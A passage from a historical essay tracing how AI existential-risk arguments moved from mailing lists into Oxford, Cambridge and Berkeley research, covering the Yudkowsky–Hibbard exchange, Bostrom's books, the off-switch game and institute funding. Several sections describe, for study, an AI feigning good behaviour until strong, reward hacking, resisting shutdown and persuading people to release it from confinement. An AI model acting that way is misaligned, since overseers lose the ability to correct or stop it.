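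Bostrom's main change was to group AI with nuclear war, engineered diseases and asteroid impacts as an existential risk. People who doubted that superintelligence was coming had little reason to keep reading the lists, but they could accept the article's category and argue about which items belonged in it. Bostrom said that some of the gravest threats had gone "almost unrecognized", which made the lack of academic literature a reason to study them.

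### Yudkowsky's chapters in an Oxford book

*Global Catastrophic Risks* (Bostrom and Cirkovic, 2008) brought the subject to Oxford University Press, again with AI as one danger among many. Bostrom edited the book with Milan Ćirković, an astronomer in Belgrade. The physicist Cosma Shalizi read the whole draft for them, and the astronomer Martin Rees wrote the foreword. Burden recounts that Rees, in an earlier book, had placed Vinge and the futurist Ray Kurzweil at or beyond "the visionary fringe". In the foreword, he mentioned superintelligent machines and advised readers to keep their minds "open, or at least ajar".

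Yudkowsky wrote two of the chapters, one introducing experimental research on errors of human judgement and the other on AI. He told readers to start with the psychology chapter. This order suited an author without a degree, because he could cite an established literature in the psychology chapter but not in the AI chapter. In a draft of 31 August 2006, Yudkowsky (2006) wrote that, as far as he could tell, there were "no existing major works to cite" on AI.

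He kept much from the lists, including the term "Friendly AI" and the hope that AI might rescue humanity from other existential risks. His opposition to regulation had softened slightly. In 1999 he had wanted supporters to fight it and, if they lost, evade it. In the book he called restrictions on supercomputers a proposal "of dubious benefit", but said he would make no significant effort to oppose them.

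He also kept the idea of a sudden change, and illustrated it better than he had with his 1998 equation. His example was the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in December 1942. The reaction depends on k, the average number of neutrons from each fission that cause another fission. It dies out if k is below 1 and grows if k is above 1.

Fermi's reactor reached k = 1.0006, meaning that each generation of neutrons was 1.0006 times as large as the one before. A generation lasted about a tenth of a second, so two minutes contained about 1,200 generations. Since 1.0006 to the power of 1,200 is roughly 2, the neutron intensity doubled every two minutes. It doubled this slowly only because a small share of neutrons emerge about ten seconds late. Without that delay, the same k would have doubled the intensity every tenth of a second.

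The physicists had added material to the pile slowly and steadily, but its behaviour changed abruptly. Yudkowsky suggested that AI could have a similar threshold. If each self-improvement leads on average to 0.9994 further improvements, progress eventually stops, and if it leads to 1.0006, progress accelerates. The comparison shows that gradual work can have a sudden result, but not that AI has such a threshold or how long a "generation" of improvements would take.

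Hanson had already told him that this was the weakest part of the chapter. In *Two draft papers*, dated 10 June 2006, Hanson (2006) praised the psychology but found almost no argument that one isolated AI could go from negligible to overwhelmingly powerful. He wrote that knowledge grows in the largest system whose members can share it. People share ideas far more easily within their own heads than with each other, yet most innovation still comes from many people exchanging ideas. An AI would therefore need an enormous advantage in internal sharing to outrun everyone else, and Hanson asked why its improvements would not spread to other AIs and to people through copying or trade.

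The reactor example does not settle that question. In print, Yudkowsky gave three reasons for assuming large jumps: the assumption was conservative, it discouraged people from building an AI they did not understand, and he thought such jumps were probable. He had given Goertzel the first reason in 2000.

### Hibbard's objection, June 2006

The exchange with Hibbard shows how a list argument got into print. On 4 June, Yudkowsky (2006) sent both chapters to SL4, the Extropians list and six other addresses in a message titled *Two draft papers*. He called the AI chapter the new standard introduction to Friendly AI and said there was still time to correct gross mistakes.

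The chapter quoted at length from a 2001 article by Hibbard, including the happiness proposal that he and Yudkowsky had already argued over on SL4. In that version, designers would take what simple machines had learned about recognising happiness and hard-wire it into more intelligent ones. Yudkowsky used this as his example of a technical failure, meaning code that does not do what its programmers think it does.

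Yudkowsky explained the failure with a story about the US Army. In the story, researchers trained a neural network on 50 photographs of camouflaged tanks and 50 of empty forest. It then sorted another 100 photographs perfectly, but did no better than chance in the Pentagon's tests. The tank photographs were from cloudy days and the forest photographs from sunny ones, so the network had learned to recognise the weather. Yudkowsky asked whether an AI with Hibbard's values might make a similar mistake and fill the galaxy with tiny molecular smiley faces (in 2003, he had imagined mannequins).

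Hibbard replied to Yudkowsky the next day with three objections. He said he had never proposed using the army's kind of network. He argued that a superintelligence would recognise people better than people do, so it would not mistake a smiley face for a person. He also said he had changed his design in a 2004 paper, which replaced the hard-wired values with two learning processes. One keeps learning what human happiness is and is rewarded when people agree with it. The other learns how to act and is rewarded for human happiness, as the first process defines it.

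In his reply, Yudkowsky explained why he had chosen Hibbard as his example. The editors wanted him to quote named people who held the views he was attacking. He had met most of those views in conversation or on email lists, and he thought it unfair to hold an email written in thirty minutes to the standard of a published paper. So he looked for a journal article and found Hibbard's. (He called the source a peer-reviewed AI journal, but it was *Computer Graphics*, a publication of a computer graphics society.) Because of this academic convention, Hibbard came to represent a mistake that, by Yudkowsky's account, many AI researchers had made.

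On 7 June Hibbard asked Yudkowsky whether he was predicting that a machine that learns from rewards was bound to be unintelligent, or that it could be intelligent and still be unfriendly. The smiley-face example seemed to need a machine clever enough to run the galaxy but too stupid to recognise a human being. Hibbard also withdrew the hard-wiring proposal and asked for a stronger test case. One example was a machine that keeps relearning what people are like, averages happiness across them so that it gains nothing by increasing their number, and counts the dead as maximally unhappy so that it has no reason to kill miserable people.

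In his answer of 12 June, Yudkowsky distinguished between telling two things apart and classifying them the way somebody wants. Any computer can tell a smiley face from a smiling person, because the two images contain different data. But the images don't show which of them should count as "happy". The AI has to learn that from its training, and a rule that fits every training example may classify new cases in a way the AI's designers never wanted. Even a network the size of a planet would have this problem if it were trained on the same photographs.

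In his last message, on 15 June, Hibbard correctly told Yudkowsky that reinforcement learning is a general way of stating a problem. Many different algorithms might solve it, so the failure of one proves little about the rest. He added that people largely agree about what counts as a human being, and that an intelligent machine would learn to agree with them if it were rewarded for agreement. But the machine would then have to classify agreement correctly, and Yudkowsky had already imagined it satisfying its goal with tiny speakers that chirp "Yes! Good job!"

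The printed chapter in Bostrom and Cirkovic still contains the 2001 quotation and the smiley faces. In one footnote, Yudkowsky admits that the tank story may be apocryphal, as he could not find a first-hand report of it. In another, he describes the two-layer design, directs readers to both men's responses and notes that Hibbard disputes the comparison with reinforcement learning in general. Yudkowsky had told Hibbard that he would use this footnote to say Hibbard's proposal had changed and to cite the 2004 paper. He did neither, so a reader would not learn that Hibbard had given up the idea the chapter criticizes.

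In *Reply to AIRisk*, a web page he wrote for the chapter's footnote to cite, Hibbard (2006) accused Yudkowsky of preferring "drama over reason". Yudkowsky was right about the technical problem, but Hibbard had a fair complaint about how the chapter represented him. They had room for both arguments on the mailing list, while the book included the memorable example and left the rest to a footnote.

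### Chalmers and his commentators

Chalmers was already famous for his work on consciousness when he took up the subject. An invitation to speak at the Singularity Institute's 2009 summit prompted him to write *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis* (2010), published in the *Journal of Consciousness Studies*. He noted that most discussion of the subject had taken place outside universities, and he thought academics were wrong to neglect it. He thanked Michael Vassar, then the institute's president, and Drew McDermott, an AI professor at Yale, among others, for their comments.

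Chalmers turned the intelligence explosion into an argument with numbered premises. The first is that there will be human-level AI. The second is that if there is, AI more intelligent than any human will soon follow. The third is that if that happens, there will soon be AI as far beyond us as we are beyond mice. Each premise holds "absent defeaters", such as a war or a decision to stop. Chalmers allowed centuries for the first step, whereas Vinge and Yudkowsky had spoken of decades.

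Chalmers linked the lists' dispute over machine values to one already familiar to philosophers. If Hume was right that reason does not determine what we value, a superintelligence could have any goal. If Kant was right that morality follows from reason, a sufficiently rational machine might be moral. Readers could now see that a premise of the Friendly AI argument was a contested position in ethics. Chalmers still wrote about transhumanist subjects, and much of the paper's second half is about uploading, the transfer of a mind to a computer, and whether the person would survive it.

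The journal published more than twenty replies in 2012. Hanson agreed that machines would far surpass people within centuries but thought this followed from extending past trends. He compared the conflict between people and their machines to the ordinary conflict between generations, and saw little value in the added analysis. Carl Shulman and Bostrom examined a different step, the inference that if blind evolution produced intelligence, engineers can too. They pointed out that only beings whose evolution produced intelligence can ask the question, so our own existence is weaker evidence than it seems. Shulman and Bostrom were sympathetic to the case but found a gap in it, which sympathisers had seldom done in the debate between Yudkowsky and Hibbard.

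### *Superintelligence*, and why it was a book

According to Sandberg (2024), in *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024*, Bostrom began a book on existential risk in 2009 and found that the AI chapter kept growing. People at a conference in Oxford read an early manuscript in January 2011, and a study group at FHI discussed later versions. Oxford University Press published the resulting book on AI, *Superintelligence*, in 2014.

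Burden fairly describes the book as a collation of existing ideas. Readers of the lists would have recognised the fast takeoff, the AI that persuades people to release it from confinement, and Yudkowsky's proposal to give an AI the wishes people would have if they knew more and thought faster. Bostrom organised these ideas into a system. He compared routes to superintelligence, separated methods that limit what a machine can do from methods that shape its goals, and looked for ways each could fail.

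In his paperclip example, a machine told to make as many paperclips as possible converts the Earth into a factory. Asking for just one million does not solve the problem, because the machine still maximises the probability that it has met the target. It can never be quite certain that it has counted correctly, so it has a reason to go on checking, and it may convert the Earth into equipment for counting paperclips. Burden observes that people do not obviously maximise anything, and that it is unclear whether a superintelligence would have to.

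The computer scientist Ernest Davis raised different objections in a 2015 review for the journal *Artificial Intelligence*. He doubted that much greater intelligence brings correspondingly great power, and he thought that teaching a machine ethics might be easier than Bostrom supposed. He suggested naming some admirable people, now dead, and telling the machine to do nothing that most of them would seriously have objected to. Rob Bensinger of MIRI replied that a superintelligence might understand what those people would say and still not care. This reply answers Davis's point about ethics better than his doubt about power, and it is close to the point Yudkowsky had tried to make to Hibbard.

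A book suited this argument because the conclusion depends on a chain of unfamiliar steps, and a reader who sees only one step can easily dismiss the argument. Even a chapter had little room. Yudkowsky told Hibbard that he would have preferred a mathematically exact example, Marcus Hutter's theoretical agent AIXI, but introducing it would have taken far too much space. Journal authors are also expected to add to an existing literature in one discipline, and this argument had hardly any literature and no obvious discipline. Sandberg recalls that FHI's early staff felt strong pressure to write papers that were "academically legible", sometimes on less relevant topics. Bostrom, however, was willing to edit a book that included the argument.

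Journals did publish some work on the subject. Chalmers was well known enough to get a very long paper published, and in 2012 Bostrom set out the orthogonality thesis and instrumental convergence in *Minds and Machines*. Each was a single step of the argument, short enough for an article. Rejection letters would be better evidence of journals' resistance than Sandberg's recollections.

### From extinction to accidents

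*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* had different authors and was meant for a different kind of reader. Dario Amodei and Chris Olah, then at Google, wrote it with colleagues from Google, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley, and released it online in June 2016 without journal review. They thanked Peter Norvig of Google, Toby Ord of FHI and Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy for comments. Ord and Karnofsky worried about human extinction, which the paper hardly discusses.

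| | Bostrom's 2002 article | *Superintelligence*, 2014 | *Concrete Problems*, 2016 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What goes wrong | Programmers give a superintelligence a mistaken goal | A superintelligence with the wrong goal takes control of the future | A badly designed machine learning system causes an accident |
| Example | The solar system becomes a calculating device | The Earth becomes a paperclip factory | A cleaning robot knocks over a vase |
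| What people could lose | Their lives, or the chance to become posthuman | Their lives, and a future across the reachable universe | Whatever the system can damage |
| Proposed response | Foresight, and developing protective technologies before dangerous ones | Solving the control problem in advance | Experiments on existing kinds of system |

The transhumanist goals faded gradually. By 2014 Bostrom wrote less about posthumanity and more about humanity's "cosmic endowment", the resources within its reach in space, which he estimated could support at least 10^58 simulated human lives. The loss of an immense future was still central to his argument. Amodei and colleagues left this idea out altogether. They said that accidents could be discussed productively without invoking extreme scenarios involving superintelligence, which could make the discussion needlessly speculative.

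The problems changed less than the stakes did. By 2008 Yudkowsky had turned his complaint about Hibbard's AI into a general warning about systems that work in one context and fail when the context changes. In Bostrom's 2014 version, the "treacherous turn", an AI behaves well while it is weak because it is waiting until it is strong. The 2016 agenda includes "distributional shift", in which a system faces conditions that differ from its training, as when a robot that learned to clean offices starts work in a factory. It also includes "reward hacking", as when a robot rewarded for seeing no mess closes its eyes.

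This translation made the problems testable. A graduate student could build a small simulated robot, change its surroundings and measure what happened, without holding any view about the year 2100. But these small experiments left out some of the danger. A robot that malfunctions on an unfamiliar factory floor is not trying to deceive anyone, and its owner can switch it off. Strategic deception and irreversible mistakes, the features that made Bostrom's case so alarming, were the hardest to reproduce in a laboratory in 2016.

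### From Friendly AI to alignment and safety

The terminology changed over the same years. "Friendly AI" had always needed explaining, and in the 2008 chapter Yudkowsky was still telling readers that the capital F distinguished his technical term from ordinary friendliness. Critch and Krueger (2020), in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, list five technical research agendas from 2014 to 2018, none with "friendly" in its title. MIRI, which had done most to promote the old term, called its 2014 agenda *Aligning Superintelligence with Human Interests*. The title of its 2016 agenda also referred to alignment, but with "advanced machine learning systems" in place of "superintelligence". The other titles use "robust and beneficial" AI, "safety" and "agent alignment".

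"Alignment" also differs slightly in meaning from "Friendly AI". Yudkowsky had defined a Friendly AI by its benefit to humanity. Under Burden's definition, an aligned system acts on the values of a particular entity, which may be humanity, one person or one institution. A machine that perfectly obeys a company could therefore count as aligned. The new word makes it easier to do technical work without first settling whose values matter, a question Hibbard had wanted voters and governments to decide.

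In the same years, researchers stated old worries more exactly. List subscribers had argued about whether anyone could restrain a superintelligence by force. Nate Soares of MIRI and colleagues asked how much a machine should value letting someone press its off switch. As Burden explains their result, a machine that values shutdown too little will resist it, and one that values it too highly will provoke people into pressing the switch. If its designers balance the two exactly, the machine has an incentive to take large risks and then force a shutdown if the outcome is less than excellent. A reader can check this reasoning without believing that superintelligence is near.

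By 2020 some researchers concerned with existential risk found the more respectable term "safety" too broad. Critch, at Berkeley, and Krueger, in Montreal, wrote that they knew of no technical research agenda that explicitly discussed existential risk from AI at length. They suggested that computer scientists were not used to writing about the harm their work might do, that science fiction had put academics off the subject, and that most relevant research also applied to smaller problems that were easier to explain. They welcomed that overlap, but used the term "existential safety" because "safety" now covered such things as self-driving cars. They warned that a technique that works on present systems but fails on more powerful ones could give people a false sense of security.

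## What the institutes' own records and memoirs show

Bostrom wrote *Superintelligence* while he was director of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), and most of what is known about the institute's founding comes from people who worked there. Sandberg, who joined FHI in January 2006 and stayed until it closed, warns that his final report is neither unbiased nor complete. The journalist Tom Ough interviewed former staff for a book, *The Anti-Catastrophe League* (2025), and a magazine article, *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute*. The magazine received money from Open Philanthropy, which was also FHI's largest donor.

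The university has published much less. The Oxford Martin School, the part of the university that first funded FHI, covers the institute's history in two sentences on its web page *The Future of Humanity Institute*. According to the page, the School's money founded FHI in 2005 and direct funding ended in 2012. Sandberg adds that the School continued to support FHI through a related programme until 2014.

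### How Bostrom got an institute

Bostrom joined Oxford's philosophy faculty in 2003 on a British Academy fellowship, according to an online chronology, *Timeline of Future of Humanity Institute*. He had co-founded the World Transhumanist Association in 1998. Another young Oxford philosopher, Julian Savulescu, shared Bostrom's interest in human enhancement, the use of medicine and technology to improve healthy people's abilities. Savulescu told him that James Martin, who had grown rich in information technology, was planning to pay for research about the future. Bostrom put his case to the university's development office, which deals with donors.

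FHI staff tell a more dramatic story, in which the university seated Bostrom next to Martin at a dinner for donors and Bostrom won him over by talking about existential risk and transhumanism. Ough repeats the story but calls it lore. Martin died in 2013. Bostrom says there was no single turning point, and he no longer remembers which dinner happened when.

In 2005 Martin gave Oxford what was then the largest donation in its history. The donation created the James Martin 21st Century School, later renamed the Oxford Martin School, and a small part of the money paid for a few people at FHI for three years. Sandberg finds it surprising that the institute ever started. He writes that academic funders like research to have prestige, a track record, a clear target and a home discipline, and that FHI had none of these. Martin did not insist on them, because he already believed that humanity faced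 a "make or break century".

The enthusiasm of one donor, Martin, made the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) possible, but he was not paying for a theory about AI. His School also supported institutes for infectious diseases and the environment. A web page from FHI's first months lists four programmes: global catastrophic risks, "maximizing human potential", the ethics of human enhancement, and the impacts of future technologies. The page mentions artificial intelligence once, alongside molecular manufacturing. On it, the institute promised to supply a background missing from "bioethical and biopolitical discussions", which suggests Bostrom expected his first academic audience to be ethicists rather than computer scientists.

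### Among the ethicists

Oxford had opened the Uehiro Centre for Practical Ethics in 2003, with Savulescu as its director. FHI developed "inside and alongside" the centre, in Sandberg's words, and for years the two shared a cramped office building called Littlegate House. Savulescu also ran the Program on the Ethics of the New Biosciences within Martin's School. In November 2006 its *BEP Newsletter* (2006) reported a joint party with FHI, attended by Martin, and a weekly reading group that included Bostrom and his colleague Rebecca Roache. It also reported that a ranking of philosophy departments had put Oxford in the top group for applied ethics, so FHI, though new and odd, had neighbours with a good reputation.

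The faculty's philosophers helped choose the staff. They interviewed Sandberg in July 2005, and he impressed them by explaining some neuroscience, the subject of his doctorate, and by knowing how to design websites. He and Bostrom shared a background in the Extropians list, but the panel had ordinary academic reasons to hire him. According to the memoirs, Bostrom began with three researchers, and the chronology lists four by December 2006, none of them hired to work on AI: Sandberg, Roache (enhancement), Rafaela Hillerbrand (decisions under uncertainty) and Nicholas Shackel (ethical theory).

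When Sandberg arrived, he and Bostrom lodged with Derek Parfit, one of the most influential moral philosophers of the time. In 1984 Parfit had argued that a war that killed everyone would be far worse than one that killed 99% of people, because it would also prevent all future generations. In 2003 Bostrom published a related argument in the journal *Utilitas*, in which he weighed a small cut in existential risk against a long delay in settling space.

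The second feature of the framing, the loss of all future lives, is at least as likely to have come from academic philosophy as from the mailing lists. People on the lists had not fully worked out the calculation of that loss, while moral philosophers had been discussing how to count future people for decades. Bostrom could therefore publish the calculation in a philosophy journal without asking readers to believe anything about superintelligence.

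### Why enhancement came first

FHI's first large project was ENHANCE, which the European Union funded from 2006 to 2008. The Oxford team, shared between FHI and the Uehiro Centre, studied ways to improve memory, attention and other mental abilities. Such work already had an audience. Sandberg and Savulescu presented two papers at a world congress of bioethics in August 2006, and Savulescu spoke to MPs and peers that summer as they began an inquiry into performance-enhancing drugs in sport. Researchers worried about superintelligence had no comparable congress or inquiry to address.

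Bostrom and Sandberg were transhumanists who cared about enhancement, so it was not just a cover for other interests. They also found ways to argue for it that did not depend on transhumanism. The best example is the "reversal test", which Bostrom and Toby Ord published in the journal *Ethics* in 2006. Under this test, someone who thinks it would be bad to raise human intelligence has to consider whether it would be good to lower it. If they think that would be bad too, they are claiming that the present level is about the best possible, and ought to explain why. If they cannot, they may be favouring the present level only because it already exists.

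Opponents of enhancement can pass the test, for instance by showing that any change would be dangerous or expensive. But the test puts the burden of proof on them, and it relies on a point about bias that any ethicist can assess. Work of this kind did well, and by 2011 FHI's most cited article was a survey of cognitive enhancement by Bostrom and Sandberg, according to the *Timeline of Future of Humanity Institute*.

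### Academic legibility

Early staff felt pressed to write "academically legible" papers, meaning ones that referees, funders and appointment panels in an existing discipline could recognise and judge. Some of the pressure was financial. FHI had few unrestricted funds, so its staff applied for academic grants and then had to do the research they had promised. In a footnote, Sandberg quotes a complaint that the need to "chase academic funding pots" forced the institute into less relevant work. Hiring added to the pressure, because people from outside FHI sat on its appointment panels.

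The effect shows in how FHI described itself. Sandberg collected its mission statements from archived copies of its website. In October 2005, the institute planned to study how technology might "change human beings and transform the human condition". By October 2008, its mission was to bring "excellent scholarship to bear on big picture questions for humanity", which Sandberg calls blander. Bostrom began the abstract of an Oxford seminar, *The Future of Humanity* (2007), by conceding that people often saw the subject as one for "idle speculation".

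A 2009 FHI job advert reads much like one for any other philosophy post. *PostDoc with Nick Bostrom at Oxford* (2009), a blog's copy of the advert, lists FHI's areas of work as catastrophic risks, probability and rationality, future technologies, and human enhancement, with no mention of AI. The researcher would also have to help the philosophy faculty with examining and administration. One reader commented that the advert was appearing anywhere to do with futurism, transhumanism or computer ethics, so FHI was still recruiting partly from its founders' old circles.

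Staff dealt with the pressure partly by delivering what ENHANCE had promised and using the time it gave them to pursue the questions they cared about more. They also produced 40 journal papers and 43 other articles and chapters between November 2005 and July 2007, though Sandberg admits that they may have written a fair number to satisfy grants. When a subject did not suit a journal, they could publish it themselves, as Sandberg and Bostrom did in 2008 with a long report on how to copy a human brain into software. That July, staff held a conference on global catastrophic risks. The trade paper Times Higher Education covered it in *Beyond the gloom and doom* (2008), quoting Bostrom's call for "the most cost-effective steps to make the world safer".

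They also worked on methods, which could be useful to an established field and to their own concerns at once. In "Probing the Improbable", Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg asked how far to trust a calculation that a disaster is extremely unlikely. The calculation might be wrong, so the real probability has two parts:

P(disaster) = P(disaster if the argument is sound) × P(the argument is sound) + P(disaster if it is flawed) × P(it is flawed)

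Suppose physicists calculate that a new particle accelerator has a one in a billion chance of destroying the Earth. Suppose also that one such calculation in a thousand contains a serious error, and that the risk in those cases is one in ten thousand. The possibility of error then contributes a risk of one in ten million, which is a hundred times the physicists' figure and makes up almost all of the total.

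The *Journal of Risk Research* published the paper, and its authors applied their reasoning to real safety reports on accelerators. By the same reasoning, a clever proof that AI is harmless is not enough reason to relax, because it may contain mistakes, as may arguments that AI is dangerous.

The need to satisfy funders and journals still shaped the institute's choices in 2012. In a LessWrong discussion, *Room for more funding at the Future of Humanity Institute*, a researcher, apparently Stuart Armstrong, said that more money would free staff from "slavishly following the requirements of the grants" and probably lead to more work on AI risk. The researcher also described FHI as "rather conventional in organisation" and said that it judged itself partly by how many of its papers journals accepted.

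Two years later the pattern had hardly changed. Beckstead (2014), in *A conversation with Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh on 24 April 2014*, recorded that academic and industry funders supplied more than 80% of FHI's budget. Beckstead worked at FHI and warned readers about possible bias, but the notes were made at the time and give specific figures. Bostrom and Daniel Dewey could work almost entirely on what they thought most important. The other researchers had a good deal of freedom but faced "fairly substantial constraints" from their funders. A private donor, Alexander Tamas, was paying for Dewey's AI safety fellowship.

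As donors later gave the institute more freedom, its staff felt less need to publish in the usual places. Niel Bowerman, its assistant director from 2015 to 2017, told Ough that the philosophy faculty valued well-cited papers in prestigious journals, while at FHI "the currency was cool ideas that could improve the world".

### The turn to AI

Sandberg gives two accounts of how important AI was in the early years. In one passage he calls it a major focus "since the earliest days". In another he writes that staff had long discussed the risk and that it was among their main concerns, but it "wasn't yet a core part of our academic research". The founding web page and the 2009 advert support the second account. Bostrom and his colleagues were worried about AI well before they had posts or projects devoted to it.

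FHI's focus shifted toward AI over about three years. In 2009 Bostrom began the book whose AI chapter outgrew the rest. By 2010 the institute's work on human enhancement was winding down, partly because the academic debate had settled into fixed positions. In January 2011 FHI held the Winter Intelligence Conference, its first conference explicitly about AI. Demis Hassabis, from the newly founded DeepMind, was one of the speakers. Sandberg writes that FHI hired Armstrong and Dewey as technical AI safety researchers in 2011 and 2012, though Armstrong had already written an FHI report on controlling AI in 2010. The institute then had seven full-time researchers, more than ever before.

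The most likely explanation for the turn is that Bostrom and Sandberg had brought the concern with them from the lists, and that the book gave them a reason to work on it full time. Ough connects the turn to the end of an "AI winter", a period of slow progress and low interest, in the early 2010s. This fits the dates poorly, because Bostrom had started the chapter, and the conference had taken place, before deep learning took off in 2012. Open Philanthropy made its first major grant to FHI in 2017, too late to explain the turn. A few private donors did give money between 2008 and 2010, and some may have hoped for work on AI.

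These are the years with the fewest records. FHI published progress reports from 2006 and an achievements report for 2008 to 2010, but the chronology lists none for 2011 to 2015. Ó hÉigeartaigh, who managed the institute's projects, told Beckstead that FHI did write reports for its institutional funders but the funders had asked it not to keep them online, which partly explains the gap. The account of the turn therefore depends heavily on memories, publications and conference pages.

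The fifth feature, the separation of superintelligence from AI's ordinary harms, also came partly from how Oxford organised its research. In 2011 Bostrom became director of a second, closely related programme on the impacts of future technology. Two of its researchers, Carl Frey and Michael Osborne, estimated that 47% of American jobs were at risk from automation. Their work then moved to another Oxford programme, on technology and employment, while the work on superintelligence stayed at FHI. Sandberg says this was typical of the institute, which looked for neglected subjects, developed them and let others take over. Dividing research this way is sensible, but it can leave an institute studying only the most extreme dangers, even if nobody there thinks the others are unimportant.

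FHI's *Annual Review 2016* listed four core areas: AI safety, AI strategy, biotechnology safety and "macrostrategy", the study of how present actions affect humanity's long-term future. Enhancement was no longer among them. Many AI researchers doubted that there was any science in AI safety, so FHI staff began to publish at AI conferences, again making the institute's work legible to outsiders, this time computer scientists. In a 2016 paper, for example, Armstrong and Laurent Orseau asked how to interrupt a machine that learns from rewards without teaching it to avoid interruptions.

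The political scientist Allan Dafoe started FHI's Governance of AI Program in 2017 on the premise that a technical solution might not be enough, because somebody would still have to make companies and governments use it. In 2013, Armstrong, Bostrom and Carl Shulman had already examined one reason they might not use it, with a mathematical model of a race to build AI. Each team in the model can go faster by taking fewer precautions, and the winner's precautions determine whether there is a disaster. Adding teams makes the race more dangerous. Surprisingly, giving teams better information about each other does too, because a team that knows it is slightly behind also knows that a few shortcuts could put it ahead.

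The governance programme became FHI's largest team and left Oxford in 2021 to become an independent organisation. The programme weakened the fourth feature of the framing, the belief in a technical remedy, by returning to Hibbard's question on SL4 about who would own the machines. A group of specialists answered it at FHI, although Hibbard had wanted a mass movement to do so.

FHI also allowed competing views of the danger. In 2019 Drexler published his rival picture there, one of many separate AI services. Ough calls him an early hire, but Sandberg says he joined in 2011. Just before the pandemic the institute had about 40 staff, and Sandberg remembers desks "crammed into every conceivable space". A hiring freeze then began its decline.

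### Cambridge's two centres

CSER began with better-known founders and much less money. Huw Price held a chair in philosophy at Cambridge, and Martin Rees was a former president of the Royal Society, Britain's national academy of science. Price later described meeting the third founder, Jaan Tallinn, in a shared taxi in Copenhagen in 2011. Tallinn told him that in his pessimistic moments he thought he was more likely to die in an AI accident than from cancer or heart disease. Yudkowsky's blog writing had made Tallinn concerned about AI, and Tallinn, who was also a donor, brought an argument from the mailing lists to Cambridge.

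In April 2014, two years after its founding, CSER still had no research programme. All three founders had other full-time jobs, and the European Research Council had narrowly turned down a large proposal. Ó hÉigeartaigh told Beckstead that the first priority was to find money. The second was to build networks and put influential people on the advisory boards, because CSER needed to be "powerful", both academically and politically, to turn research into policy. Rees was organising workshops for senior scientists and policymakers. CSER did not arise independently of FHI, which counted CSER's creation among its own achievements. Ó hÉigeartaigh was moving from Oxford to run the centre four days a week.

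CSER changed the framing, however. It studied AI alongside engineered diseases and environmental collapse, and its simpler definition of existential risk did not require anyone to value a posthuman future. CSER kept the stakes of the second feature but put less emphasis on goal-directed agents and sudden change. It favoured good advice to governments more often than a technical solution.

Cambridge's second centre, the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, opened in 2016 with a large grant from the Leverhulme Trust, a British research charity, and partners at Oxford, Imperial College London and Berkeley. Price was its academic director, and the philosopher Stephen Cave ran it. The centre rejected the fifth of the five features more clearly than the other four. Its researchers studied bias, privacy, the stories people tell about machines and the intelligence of animals, as well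 as the control of very advanced AI. In 2019 Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh argued in *Nature Machine Intelligence* that dividing the field into near-term and long-term concerns was a mistake, since many problems belong to both and today's decisions shape later ones.

As of 2026, Cambridge's Institute for Technology and Humanity, which the university launched in 2023, includes CSER, the Leverhulme Centre and a centre that develops AI inspired by human abilities. Cambridge researchers who study extinction therefore share an institution with people who study AI's present effects. FHI never had a similar arrangement with its philosophy faculty.

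### Berkeley and the off switch

Stuart Russell founded the Center for Human-Compatible AI at the University of California, Berkeley, in 2016. He was already one of the best-known people in AI and had written the field's standard textbook with Peter Norvig, so he did not need an ethics centre to vouch for him. He could also supervise computer science students, who could then get jobs in other computer science departments.

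In 2014 Ó hÉigeartaigh credited FHI's work with bringing about Russell's "active involvement". Russell's main address at a conference that FHI hosted in September 2013 gives this claim some support. But the first edition of Russell's textbook, from 1995, already had a section on what would happen if AI researchers succeeded. Russell therefore did not get the question from FHI, though FHI may have helped to turn it into a research programme.

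Russell's textbook had taught students to think of an AI as an agent that pursues the objective its designers give it. He came to believe that this standard approach was a mistake, because designers cannot write down everything people want. He proposed instead building machines that are uncertain about human preferences and learn about them from what people do.

In 2016 Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Russell and two Berkeley colleagues used a simple game to show why the uncertainty might help. A robot is considering an action worth U to a person. The person knows U, but the robot does not. The robot can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and let the person decide whether to switch it off. Acting is worth the average of U, and switching off is worth zero. If the robot lets the person decide, a sensible person allows the action only when U is positive, so this option is worth the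 average of whichever is larger, U or zero. That is never less than the value of acting or switching off.

For example, the action may be equally likely to bring a benefit of 10 or a loss of 8. Acting at once is worth 1 on average. Waiting for the person to decide is worth 5, since the person allows the action in the good case and blocks it in the bad one. The robot leaves its off switch alone because the person has information the robot lacks.

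The game does not depend on a sudden leap to superintelligence or on the number of people who might live in the future. Russell has also applied the idea to present systems, such as social media algorithms that maximise clicks at their users' expense, so the Berkeley approach also weakens the fifth feature. The remedy is still technical, but Russell wants the whole discipline to adopt it, whereas the Singularity Institute had expected a small team to do the work. The result has limits. If the person often makes mistakes, waiting may be worth less than acting. Once the robot is certain that U is positive, waiting is worth no more than acting, so the robot has no reason to let anyone stop it.

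## What the funding records show

In 2002, donors to the Singularity Institute paid $24,000 a year for Yudkowsky's research fellowship. In 2018, one foundation offered FHI up to £13.4 million. If donors chose the field's framing, parts of that framing should appear only after the funding did, or researchers should have changed topics when they changed funders.

### The first donors

In October 2000, before he had much money to spend, Yudkowsky was already calculating lives saved per dollar. He asked subscribers to the Extropians mailing list to suppose that the Extropy Institute would spend $1 million in its lifetime and contribute 0.01% to a good outcome. With six billion people alive, that share comes to 600,000 lives, or six for every $10. He doubted that the Red Cross could save six more lives with another $1,000. Samantha Atkins, another subscriber, hoped he was joking and replied that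 reaching the singularity might destroy billions of lives instead of saving them.

Effective altruists later made this kind of comparison familiar, but Yudkowsky used it years before the movement had a name or a foundation. He counted people already alive. Unlike Bostrom's calculation, his did not yet include future generations.

The Singularity Institute began accepting tax-deductible gifts in April 2001, as Yudkowsky told the mailing list in *SingInst receives tax-exempt status!* (2001). Its co-founders Brian and Sabine Atkins paid for his research fellowship and let him live rent-free on property they owned. In November 2002 they announced that money troubles were forcing them to stop. Yudkowsky appealed for a replacement in *Finding new support for SIAI Research Fellowship* (2002) and said he would live on his savings if nobody came forward.

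Most big foundations, he wrote, had narrow interests, took months to decide, and relied on committees "whose members are afraid of looking foolish to each other". He hoped instead for a small foundation whose one or two founders could decide quickly without answering to anyone. A donor like that probably already finds the argument convincing.

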